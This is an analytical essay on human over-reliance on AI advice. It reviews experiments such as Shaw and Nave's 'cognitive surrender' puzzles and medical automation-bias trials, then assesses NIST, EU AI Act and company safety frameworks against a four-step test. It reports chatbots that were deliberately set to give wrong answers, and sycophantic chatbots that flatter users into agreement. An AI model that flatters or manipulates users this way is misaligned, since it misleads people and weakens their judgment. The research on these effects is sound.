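Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Everyone got seven puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? (Five cents, although many people think of ten.)

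Most participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. Each answer came with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people who had access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The third experiment added a group that earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

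| Puzzles solved | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong | With AI, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | about 51% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 80% figure makes the harm look larger than it was. In the first experiment, people took a wrong answer from the chatbot on about

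0.528 × 0.798 ≈ 42%

of the puzzles it got wrong, yet their accuracy on those puzzles was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people without AI. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones many people come up with anyway. Roughly two-thirds of the people who accepted one would probably have got the puzzle wrong on their own.

People with the chatbot were more confident, but nearly half of their extra confidence was justified by better performance. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without it, and they solved about 5 percentage points more puzzles. They were overconfident by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people without the chatbot.

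Payment and feedback made people better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback, and followed slightly more of the right ones. However, people with payment and feedback also did much better without AI, so they still scored about 19 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked alone. In the other group, the drop was about 12 points. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance, because each person did only one puzzle without AI.

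### Is it a mistake to follow an adviser that is usually right?

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better system can be the best policy. Their own results support this. If people kept using the chatbot as they did in the first experiment, and it was right on a share r of the puzzles, their accuracy would be

31.5 + (71.0 − 31.5) × r

People using the chatbot are more accurate than the 45.8% they managed alone whenever it is right more than about 36% of the time. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised average accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points in every group except the one with payment and feedback. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, their accuracy would be 69%.

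Participants also had no particular reason to expect deliberately wrong answers. Shaw and Nave counted every acceptance of a wrong answer as surrender, without observing whether the person had tried to check it. They therefore treated someone who thought hard and found the explanation convincing the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

Still, some of these errors were easy to catch. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which anyone can work out in a few seconds. By contrast, Marcoccia and colleagues asked people to check the colour of a uniform in a half-remembered film, which nobody can do without finding the film. Accepting the chatbot's answer to the bat-and-ball question is more clearly a failure of critical thinking, though a small one when nothing depends on the answer.

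The confidence ratings are better evidence of poor calibration. In the third experiment, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. A person can reasonably follow an adviser most of the time, but should be less confident when a particular answer doesn't make sense.

### Doctors with misleading advice

Medical trials involve higher-stakes decisions, although most use written cases instead of patients. In a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, 457 clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when given systematically biased AI advice. Newer trials use chatbots, which can suggest a wrong diagnosis and also give reasons for it.

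One of these, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. Doctors whose AI advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice had no errors.

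Both groups worked with GPT-4o, so the gap between them doesn't show that bad advice made doctors perform worse than they would have alone. Some of the gap may come from the help the other group received.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy well below that baseline. Right advice reportedly raised the probability of an accurate decision by "a factor of ten", which presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't increase tenfold. If people were right half the time on their own, odds ten times higher would make them right 91% of the time. On those figures, following the AI would be a good policy unless it was wrong fairly often.

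Less experienced staff seem to accept wrong AI advice more often. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports this for non-specialists and junior trainees. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, more advanced trainees were much less susceptible to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). Only 20 trainees took part, so the true difference could be far smaller. But it makes sense that experience would help, because a doctor needs some knowledge of a disease to notice that a fluent account of it is wrong.

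### What makes an answer convincing?

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much an AI's arguments add to the effect of its answer alone. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly about science and probability. They then got advice on five of the questions and answered those five again.

In one of the four experiments, some students discussed the five questions with a chatbot, and others saw only a line naming one answer as correct. On the final question, the students had answered correctly and were 95% sure on average, but the AI always argued against their answer. Of the students who talked to the chatbot, 42% changed their minds, compared with 17% of those who saw only the line.

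Conversation also helped people recognise good advice. On the first four questions, students who talked to the AI without getting feedback accepted 81% of the right answers it argued for and 48% of the wrong ones, counting only cases where they had disagreed with it at first. Students who saw only the line accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. The comparison isn't perfect, because different students got the right and the wrong advice, but people can apparently judge an argument as well as be swayed by it.

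In another of the experiments, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 on 83% of questions and with human advisers on 65%. The human advisers were other participants, who had to defend a randomly assigned answer that was often not their own, and GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as theirs, so the result doesn't show that people trust AI more than human experts.

Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success in Jones and colleagues' conversations. The researchers did not randomise flattery, so the AI may have flattered people who were already starting to agree. Experiments by Rathje and colleagues in 2025 provide better evidence about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more certain of their political views and more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits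 such as intelligence.

Sycophancy could harm calibration in a way that wrong answers alone do not. A user who disagrees with a chatbot has a reason to check which view is right. If the chatbot agrees with whatever the user already thinks, the user loses that reason and may count the agreement as independent support.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, cite evidence that people over-rely less on a system that expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but ...". Explanations, by contrast, don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

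### Rejecting good advice

Based on research on how people take advice from each other, we would expect them to rely too little on AI. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, even though moving halfway would make them more accurate.

In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors may have lost more by relying on GPT-4 too little than by relying on it too much. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors could have gained a lot by adopting its answers. But they may also have asked it worse questions than the researchers did, so under-reliance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports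 a modest improvement in a later trial of GPT-4 in patient care tasks.

Wolczynski and colleagues studied under-reliance in an experiment on personal finance. Participants made a series of decisions with AI advice that was always appropriate, and they never learned whether they or the AI had been right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the advice as the experiment went on, which can't have been a reaction to AI errors because there were none.

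The researchers think the self-described experts in the finance experiment grew tired of comparing each recommendation with their own opinion. This fits a field study the researchers cite, in which radiologists in two of three departments found evaluating the AI's output so demanding that they stopped using it in their final judgments. However, the finance participants were experts only by their own account, and some may have had less reason than they thought to prefer their own opinion.

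These results may differ from those of Marcoccia and colleagues largely because of how sure people were of their own answers. Most of Marcoccia's participants had no idea about the film details and accepted almost anything. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with the 95%-sure students, each extra 10 points of initial confidence lowered by about a quarter the odds that the AI would change someone's mind. The confidence that protects people from bad advice when they are right also keeps them from accepting good advice when they are wrong.

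### Does experience make trust more accurate?

Jones and colleagues also varied the AI's track record. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time with some people and the wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth question, it disagreed with everyone. Only some people learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| People who adopted the AI's fifth answer | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
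|---|---|---|
| Unsure of own answer, feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of own answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Sure of own answer, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Sure of own answer, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on an AI that had been wrong four times in a row, though 61% of those who were unsure still accepted its answer. Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference to how much people relied on it, even though those in the second row afterwards rated the unreliable AI as wrong more often than the reliable one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

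These experiments may underestimate how well people notice unreliable advice in ordinary life. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each person was confidently right about two and confidently wrong about the other two. As a result, a reliable AI and an unreliable one contradicted people's confident answers equally often. When people know a subject well, most of their confident beliefs about it are true, so an AI that contradicts many of them is probably unreliable. An accountant, for example, can test a chatbot on tax rules she knows before asking about ones she doesn't.

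Trust also started high. When people first disagreed with GPT-5 about a question, before it had any track record, 83% adopted its answer. A good record could therefore raise trust only a little, and experience changed trust mainly when it revealed mistakes.

People's trust might become more accurate over months of use, as they see more mistakes. This should be easiest in work where errors show up quickly. A programmer finds out within minutes that code doesn't run, but the transport analyst may never find out that the summer holidays explained the fall in delays.

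Few studies have followed people long enough to test whether using AI changes how well their trust matches its reliability. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study of logistics professionals who came to trust an AI more over time, although they recognised its imperfections. Their trust may have become better calibrated, if they had underestimated the system at first, or they may have become complacent. Researchers would have to compare their trust with the system's accuracy at each point to tell which. The same paper describes a study of chess players in which some improved with AI feedback and others stagnated, depending on how they used it.

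*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave survey, suggests that people's trust may have moved towards over-reliance on AI for complex technical tasks. It also reports, as a more encouraging sign, that people had learned to distinguish between contexts. In the last wave, 69.6% said that using AI was not cheating in professional work, and the same share said that it was cheating in academic assessments. But these are opinions about fairness, which people can hold without knowing how often AI is wrong.

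Surveys could measure whether trust matches reliability if they asked about specific tasks. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), people's ratings of their trust in individual AI predictions correlated closely (0.87) with their ratings of how accurate those predictions were. Researchers could, for example, ask people how often a chatbot gets tax questions right, then test that chatbot on tax questions. Answers to a general question about trusting AI can't be checked this way, because reliability differs so much between tasks.

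The systems also keep changing, so a person who spends a year learning where one chatbot fails may have learned little about where the next one will. Jones and colleagues had to replace GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 for their last experiment because OpenAI had retired the older model.

### Do remedies for over-reliance work?

A remedy for over-reliance on AI should make people reject wrong advice more often without making them reject correct advice much more often. Many experiments on over-reliance include mostly or only wrong advice, so they can't show whether a remedy does this or just makes people more suspicious of all advice.

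Warnings don't seem to be enough. In their first experiments, Jones and colleagues warned all participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically. Among those who got no feedback, about nine in ten still adopted its last answer. The warning may have helped somewhat, since there was no group without it for comparison.

*Training* has a similar problem. The doctors in Pakistan still did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice after 20 hours of training. But all of them had taken the course, so untrained doctors might have done even worse. To measure how much training helps, a trial would have to randomly assign doctors to receive it or not, and include enough correct advice to detect whether trained doctors become too sceptical.

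Answering before seeing the AI's advice may reduce over-reliance, but it can also make people stick to their own mistakes, as may have happened in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel review experiment. Letting people decide whether to see advice is a weaker measure and seems to do little. When Marcoccia and colleagues' participants had the choice, they asked for advice on about five of the six questions.

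Shaw and Nave used money and feedback together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the effect. Marcoccia and colleagues used money alone, which raised the accuracy of people with bad AI advice by only 5 to 7 points. Those people were still much less accurate than people without AI. Jones and colleagues used feedback alone, and it had a large effect. Feedback may therefore matter more, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. But feedback is hard to provide at work, because an employer who could instantly tell whether each answer was right would have less need for someone to check it.

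Showing uncertainty for each case looks promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a traffic-light signal and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. They scored significantly higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations.

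The ratings came from three other language models, so these doctors had a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful. Other models may be good at spotting an error that researchers have planted in otherwise sound advice, but they might do much worse with natural errors, since models trained on similar text can share the same misconception. In that case, a green light would make doctors more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

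Withholding some advice can reduce under-reliance. In the finance experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues had the AI give no advice on some randomly chosen decisions and told participants that it advised selectively. Self-rated experts then accepted more of the advice they received, and their acceptance declined less over time. People who rated their own expertise as low tended to accept less. A company that introduced this for everyone could therefore help its most confident staff while discouraging the people who most need advice from taking it.

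Most of these remedies require time to think. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong rejected its answer and solved the puzzle themselves about 20% of the time. With a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, this fell to 6%. A warning light may be of little benefit to an analyst who has only an hour to check a long report.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* points out that most studies test a remedy in a single session, so it is also unclear how long the benefits last. Doctors may look carefully at a new traffic-light indicator for six cases and stop noticing it after several hundred. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on an older version of this problem, in which clinicians who got too many computer recommendations developed "alert fatigue" and accepted far fewer of them.

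## Do official AI risk frameworks protect these capacities?

The European Union's AI Act and guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, both warn that people may rely on AI too much. They do much less to protect people's own skills, and neither requires anyone to check whether users can still do their work without AI.

### A four-step test

A warning in a policy document may change nothing. To judge how far a document protects people from an effect of AI, we can ask four questions:

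1. Does it name the effect?
2. Does it require anyone to measure it?
3. Does it set a threshold, meaning a level that counts as too much?
4. Does it require someone to act?

US rules on workplace noise do all four. They name hearing loss as the harm. Where noise averages at least 85 decibels over a working day, employers must test workers' hearing every year. If a worker's hearing has worsened by an average of 10 decibels at certain pitches, the employer must tell the worker and provide ear protection. Like the loss of a skill, hearing loss can be slow enough that the person doesn't notice.

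A document that fails some of these steps can still be sound. It makes little sense to set a threshold for an effect that nobody can measure well, or to require action against one that may not exist. There is almost no direct evidence that AI use reduces critical thinking ability, so naming the risk and funding research may be all that is justified so far.

Official documents mostly contain rules that protect a decision from a user's mistake, but such rules don't necessarily keep users in practice. Suppose the transport office has a second analyst check every AI draft. If the second analyst notices the school holidays, the city avoids a bad decision, but neither analyst has practised writing a report. Having everyone write one report a month without AI would keep the analysts in practice, but it wouldn't catch an error in today's draft. Checks also depend on the checker's skill, so a loss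 of skill can make them less effective even if everyone follows the rules.

### NIST's general framework

NIST's guidance is voluntary, so it can suggest measurement and action but not require them. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is its general guide for organisations that build or use AI. In an appendix on how people and AI interact, NIST says researchers need to study how far people have the power and incentive to challenge AI output. It adds that data on how often and why people overrule AI may be useful.

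A count of overrides wouldn't show whether people had rejected the right drafts, though the reasons they gave would help. Even a perfect record of overrides wouldn't show what people could do without AI.

NIST is revising the framework. In 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. None of these changes concerns users' skills, though NIST could still add something on the subject.

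### NIST's guide to generative AI

NIST's companion document on generative AI has the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), but is usually called the Generative AI Profile. One of the 12 risks it lists is "human-AI configuration", which includes automation bias, over-reliance on AI, and avoiding AI without good reason. It also includes treating a chatbot as human and becoming emotionally entangled with it.

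NIST treats both over-reliance and under-reliance as problems. It expects over-reliance to develop over time, partly because the systems are becoming more reliable. Unlike Bainbridge, NIST doesn't mention that people may also lose their skills.

The omission was easier to defend when NIST published the profile in July 2024. NIST limited the profile to risks that already had some empirical evidence, and the Polish colonoscopy study and most of the withdrawal experiments came later. The newer evidence is mixed, but there is now enough for NIST to name the effect under that rule.

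The profile does apply the idea of lost practice to one skill, speaking an endangered language. NIST warns that such languages may become harder to preserve if AI systems that handle them poorly become part of everyday activities where people would otherwise have used the language. An analyst who stops calculating delays loses practice in a similar way, but NIST doesn't extend the argument to skills at work.

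NIST suggests that organisations continually track the outcomes of people working with AI. This would measure aided performance, which can improve while people's unaided skills decline. NIST also advises organisations to keep tests of human proficiency separate from tests of AI capabilities. This may mean testing people without AI, or it may mean not using tests designed for people to judge AI. Elsewhere in the profile, NIST warns that an AI's results on such tests, including professional licensing exams, don't guarantee that the AI is reliable in that profession.

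For other risks, NIST advises organisations to set minimum standards that a system must meet before deployment, and to have a plan for halting a system that poses an unacceptable risk. NIST labels every suggested action with the risks it addresses, and neither of these actions has the label for human-AI configuration. The minimum standards are for risks such as weapons information, false output and dangerous content.

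Two other suggestions come closer to protecting skill, though neither is mainly about it. NIST suggests that organisations verify that people who respond to AI incidents "demonstrate and maintain the appropriate skills and training". This standard covers lasting ability, but only for a small group of specialists. NIST also suggests that organisations test their fallback arrangements, which may include manual processing, for when AI systems from outside suppliers fail.

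An office could test its fallback by switching off the AI for a day and seeing whether its analysts can still produce reports. This resembles a withdrawal test, but it would show only whether the office as a whole could cope, since one skilled analyst could do everyone's work that day.

The phrase "critical thinking" also appears in the profile, in a goal for organisations to foster a critical, safety-first mindset. The actions NIST lists under this goal cover documentation, outside testing and management oversight. They could make an organisation more careful about the AI it builds or buys, but they don't address whether someone who uses a chatbot every day still questions what they read.

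### NIST's report on monitoring

In March 2026 NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report on how organisations monitor AI systems after release. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants in total. The report lists problems and unanswered questions and sets no rules, so it would be unfair to expect thresholds from it.

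Workshop participants did ask how to document "interpretive drift", meaning changes in people's behaviour as a result of using AI systems. They also wanted to know who the users are, because such changes matter more if the users are children or doctors. They thought organisations were making too little use of the data they already collect on how people use AI.

Rao and colleagues suggest that the monitoring of human factors may be relatively underexplored. They point out that human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and that the team identified a wider range of problems in this kind of monitoring than in others. This evidence is indirect because it depends on who came to the workshops and which papers the team included, but it is consistent with the lack of long-term research on trust.

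Even this part of the report is mostly about the AI system. Rao and colleagues define human factors monitoring as measuring how people and a system interact, for example to ensure that the system is transparent and produces good output. Among other things, participants suggested tracking how well people and AI work together over time but, as with the Generative AI Profile, this would measure their joint performance rather than the person's alone.

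Rao and colleagues exclude societal indicators and broader economic trends to keep the project manageable, so a national decline in school leavers' reasoning would be out of scope. They do include a category for large-scale impacts, and say there that organisations still lack good measures of whether AI benefits people.

They also note that AI incident reports can miss a harm that is spread across thousands of people and not visible in any one of them. For example, a doctor who overlooks a growth while the AI is switched off has no reason to report an AI incident.

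Several practical obstacles described in the report would also affect any attempt to measure unaided skill at work. Participants expected only unhappy staff to answer pop-up surveys, and one said that an organisation can take months to approve even a low-risk study of people. Employers also can't see when staff use AI through personal accounts, so an office that switched off its official system to test its analysts might overestimate their unaided skill.

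### The EU's rules for human overseers

The AI Act is law, so it can require what NIST only suggests. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for hiring, marking exams or diagnosing patients. A chatbot that drafts reports on bus delays would probably not count as high-risk.

The Act's main protection against over-reliance is its rule on human oversight. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires companies to enable overseers to stay aware of it.

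Awareness is probably a weak protection, because in the experiments on trust, neither warnings nor training reliably stopped people from following bad advice. A company could perhaps meet this part of the article with a good manual and a training course, even if overseers still accepted most wrong output.

Nobody can know whether oversight is effective without measuring how many errors the overseers catch, for instance by planting some. One could therefore argue that the word "effectively" implies a duty to measure this, but the article doesn't state one or specify what share of errors overseers may miss.

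For one use, the Act does require a particular check. Before an organisation acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, at least two competent people must verify it separately. There are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the law may treat this as disproportionate. Suppose each checker misses 10% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated. The share of false matches that gets past both is

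0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

If years of trusting the system raise each checker's miss rate to 30%, the share becomes

0.30 × 0.30 = 9%

The organisation still follows the rule, but nine times as many false matches get through. In practice even more would probably get through, because both checkers may find the same faces hard to tell apart and so miss the same false matches.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation could reasonably read this as a continuing duty, since an overseer who has lost the relevant skill no longer has the necessary competence. But the article doesn't mention retesting overseers after they have worked with the system for some time, or testing them without it.

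The colonoscopy studies show a limit of Article 14's protection. If a doctor removes harmless tissue because the AI has drawn a box around it, that may be automation bias, which the article covers. In Poland, however, the doctors found fewer growths in examinations without AI. Article 14 concerns oversight of a system while it is in use, so it doesn't apply to a colonoscopy with the AI switched off.

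### Could the EU's risk assessments cover skill?

Article 9 could cover skill loss. It requires companies to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that a high-risk system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use it as intended. After the Polish study, a company that sells AI for colonoscopy should be able to foresee deskilling. If doctors who use its product miss more growths when it is unavailable, deskilling is a risk to patients' health.

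One difficulty is that Article 9 covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through how it designs the system or what information it supplies. A company might say that hospitals decide how often doctors practise without AI. But it could design the software to hide its boxes in some examinations until the doctor has finished looking, which would provide both practice and a measurement.

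The other difficulty is that companies choose the metrics and thresholds that Article 9 requires them to set in advance and test a system against. A company could set a threshold for how many growths the AI misses but none for how many its users miss when they work without it. Article 9 therefore allows companies to test users' unaided performance but doesn't require them to.

The Act also classifies systems as high-risk partly based on what happens when they fail. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 so that systems used only for user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience, and not for safety, no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health or safety. This is a reasonable way to find dangerous malfunctions, but skill loss comes mainly from AI that works well enough for people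 to stop doing the task themselves. A very reliable and convenient assistant could therefore carry little risk by this standard and still cause a lot of deskilling.

The amendment did not change Articles 9 and 14, but it delayed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay is 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education, and 12 months for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Even the limited protection against automation bias is therefore not yet in force for these systems.

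### AI literacy and banned practices

Article 4 applies to every organisation that provides AI or uses it professionally, so it covers far more people than the rules for high-risk systems. The transport office would have to follow it. Until July 2026, these organisations had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to help staff develop it, and the European Union added that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

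EU lawmakers made this change because they thought a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would burden small companies in particular. Their concern is reasonable, since the old rule didn't define a sufficient level, and a small firm could have spent a lot of money on courses with no evidence that they work. But the new wording also removes a reason to measure what level staff have reached, because organisations no longer have to reach any level.

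AI literacy is also different from the capacities that AI might weaken. The amendment describes it as giving people the skills to make informed decisions about using AI systems. Training could help people calibrate their trust if it teaches them where a particular system tends to fail. But it wouldn't keep an analyst in practice at working out delays, and someone could know a lot about chatbots and still lose the ability to write without one.

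Article 5 prohibits, among other practices, AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this leads them to a choice that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This ban doesn't cover a student who gradually loses the habit of checking arguments because a helpful chatbot does it for her, since she hasn't been manipulated in this sense.

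The July amendment added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These harms are much clearer and more urgent, so lawmakers unsurprisingly dealt with them first. The EU keeps its lists of bans and high-risk uses under review and could still add to either. The European Commission recently assessed both lists and noted that the short time since the Act took effect limited its conclusions.

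### Results of the test

| Document | Names the effect? | Requires measurement? | Sets a threshold? | Requires action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Over-reliance** | | | | |
| NIST framework, appendix on people and AI | Partly | No, but suggests data on overrides | No | No |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Yes | No, but suggests tracking outcomes | No | No, but suggests policies on use |
| NIST monitoring report | Partly | No, but lists gaps | No | No |
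| AI Act, Article 4 | No | No | No | Yes, support for AI literacy |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | No | No | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| **Lasting loss of skill or critical thinking** | | | | |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Only for endangered languages | No | No | No, but suggests that incident staff maintain skills |
| NIST monitoring report | Partly, as changes in users' behaviour | No | No | No |
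| AI Act, Articles 9 and 26 | No | Not explicitly | Left to companies | Overseers must be competent |

The frameworks understandably set no thresholds for over-reliance. The right amount of reliance depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm an error does, so no single limit would suit every system. The lack of any required measurement is harder to justify, especially for systems whose safety depends on a person catching their mistakes.

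The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a scientific assessment and sets no rules, but it goes further in naming the lasting effects. Its section on human autonomy discusses automation bias and early evidence that AI use may weaken critical thinking. Experts on AI risk therefore regard these effects as part of their subject, though this doesn't settle whether regulators should.

### What would a threshold for skill loss look like?

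A threshold is most feasible where organisations already count successes. A hospital could record how often its doctors find growths in colonoscopies without AI, and review its use of AI if the rate falls by more than, say, 3 percentage points in a year. But a small hospital would get many false alarms. If its doctors normally find growths in 28% of patients and do 200 unaided colonoscopies a year, the typical chance difference between two years is

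√(2 × 0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 200) ≈ 4.5 percentage points

The rate would therefore drop by 3 points or more about one year in four even if the doctors' skill hadn't changed. With 1,500 unaided colonoscopies a year, this would happen only about 3% of the time, and the hospital would almost always notice a real fall of 6 points. These figures assume that every colonoscopy is independent, so the real error rates would be somewhat higher. Small hospitals could pool their data, and a regulator could ask for a comparison with hospitals that don't use AI.

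It is too early to require AI companies or employers to keep critical thinking scores above a threshold, because the available tests are too weak. Such a rule would also encourage employers to train people for the test. Requiring AI companies or employers to support research would be more useful at this stage.

### Should this be the job of AI policy?

There is a good case for leaving these effects to education, labour and health policy. The trials with students suggest that the same chatbot can help or harm people depending on how they use it. An AI regulator can't fix this by approving or rejecting the model, but a school can set supervised exams and a hospital can schedule sessions without AI.

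These institutions also know which skills matter. A medical board can decide whether doctors must be able to find growths unaided, and it might reasonably conclude one day that they needn't, just as most employers no longer test mental arithmetic. An AI law that required people to keep every skill they had before AI would stop them from giving up those they no longer need. Measuring skill involves testing people, and many would rather be tested by their school or professional body than by a technology company that already holds their conversations.

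The main weakness of this case is that AI policy itself depends on human skill. The EU allows companies to sell high-risk systems partly on the understanding that competent people will oversee them. If using a system makes its overseers less competent, the system weakens one of its own safeguards. Education policy can't deal with this, because the overseers finished their education years ago, and a health ministry has no authority over hiring or border control software.

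Many jobs, such as transport analysis, also have no equivalent of a medical board to license workers or test them after they are hired. Leaving these workers' skills to labour policy would in practice leave them to each employer. An employer has some reason to protect those skills, but it benefits from faster reports now, while the harm from deskilling may come years later and fall on someone else.

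AI companies also make decisions that schools and hospitals can't change, such as whether a chatbot gives hints or full answers by default, which can affect how much people learn. They hold the records of who used AI, when and for what. A hospital can count the growths its doctors find, but to study deskilling it also needs to know how much each doctor has used AI.

Professional bodies and schools could decide which skills people need and test those skills without AI, while AI law could make companies share usage records with researchers under privacy safeguards. For high-risk systems, the law could also require organisations to test overseers regularly on cases with known errors, both with and without the AI. Article 14 already requires effective oversight, so the EU might be able to introduce these tests through guidance, without amending the Act again.

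## Do AI companies test for these effects?

AI companies have run several useful studies of how AI affects people's skills and critical thinking. But their frontier safety frameworks, which set out when a company will restrict or withhold a model, cover other risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

### What the frameworks cover

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarise the frameworks of 12 companies as they stood around the start of the year. Sorting the risks they list gives these counts:

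| Risk | Companies that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 (all but Cohere) |
| Cyberattack | 11 (all but Naver) |
| AI that automates AI research | 6 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI) |
| Loss of control or autonomous operation | 6 (G42, Google, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI) |
| Manipulation | 3 (G42, Google, NVIDIA) |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 (Cohere, NVIDIA) |
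| Loss of skill, weaker critical thinking or poorly calibrated trust | 0 |

On this evidence, none of the frameworks names the effect, which is the first step of the four-step test for official documents, and none sets a threshold for it. Cohere's framework comes closest because it covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use. But its examples, illegal discrimination and insecure code, are faults in the AI's output, and a person can lose a skill even when the output has no faults.

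OpenAI and Anthropic have since published new documents, and the risks they add are of the same kind. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets legal requirements in California and under the EU's Code of Practice. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February and, when announcing the new version, still called it a "voluntary framework" for catastrophic risks. The changes Anthropic (2026) lists from then until May include revised thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research, but none concerns users' abilities. The newest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

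Critics who want broader frameworks also don't seem to object that these effects are left out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta only 25% for its coverage of known risks, and its examples of what was missing were nuclear and radiological risks, persuasion, loss of control and AI research.

A threshold can make a company act quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that in August 2026 the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced this the day after reaching that conclusion. Its framework requires it to halt further development at the critical level until its safeguards meet a set standard. Nothing in the framework's list of risks would require a similar response if OpenAI learned that a model made trainee doctors worse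 at diagnosis.

### Why manipulation is a different risk

Manipulation tests measure how far a model can change what people believe or do. A manipulated person has failed to judge a claim properly, but these tests don't show whether using AI has weakened people's critical thinking. To detect that, researchers have to measure what people can do without the model, usually after months of using it. A trainee could have an honest, accurate chatbot write every report and never learn to write one, and the chatbot would still do well on a manipulation test.

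The two risks affect each other. People who have stopped questioning what a chatbot tells them are probably easier to manipulate, so a model could become more dangerous after its release even if it doesn't change.

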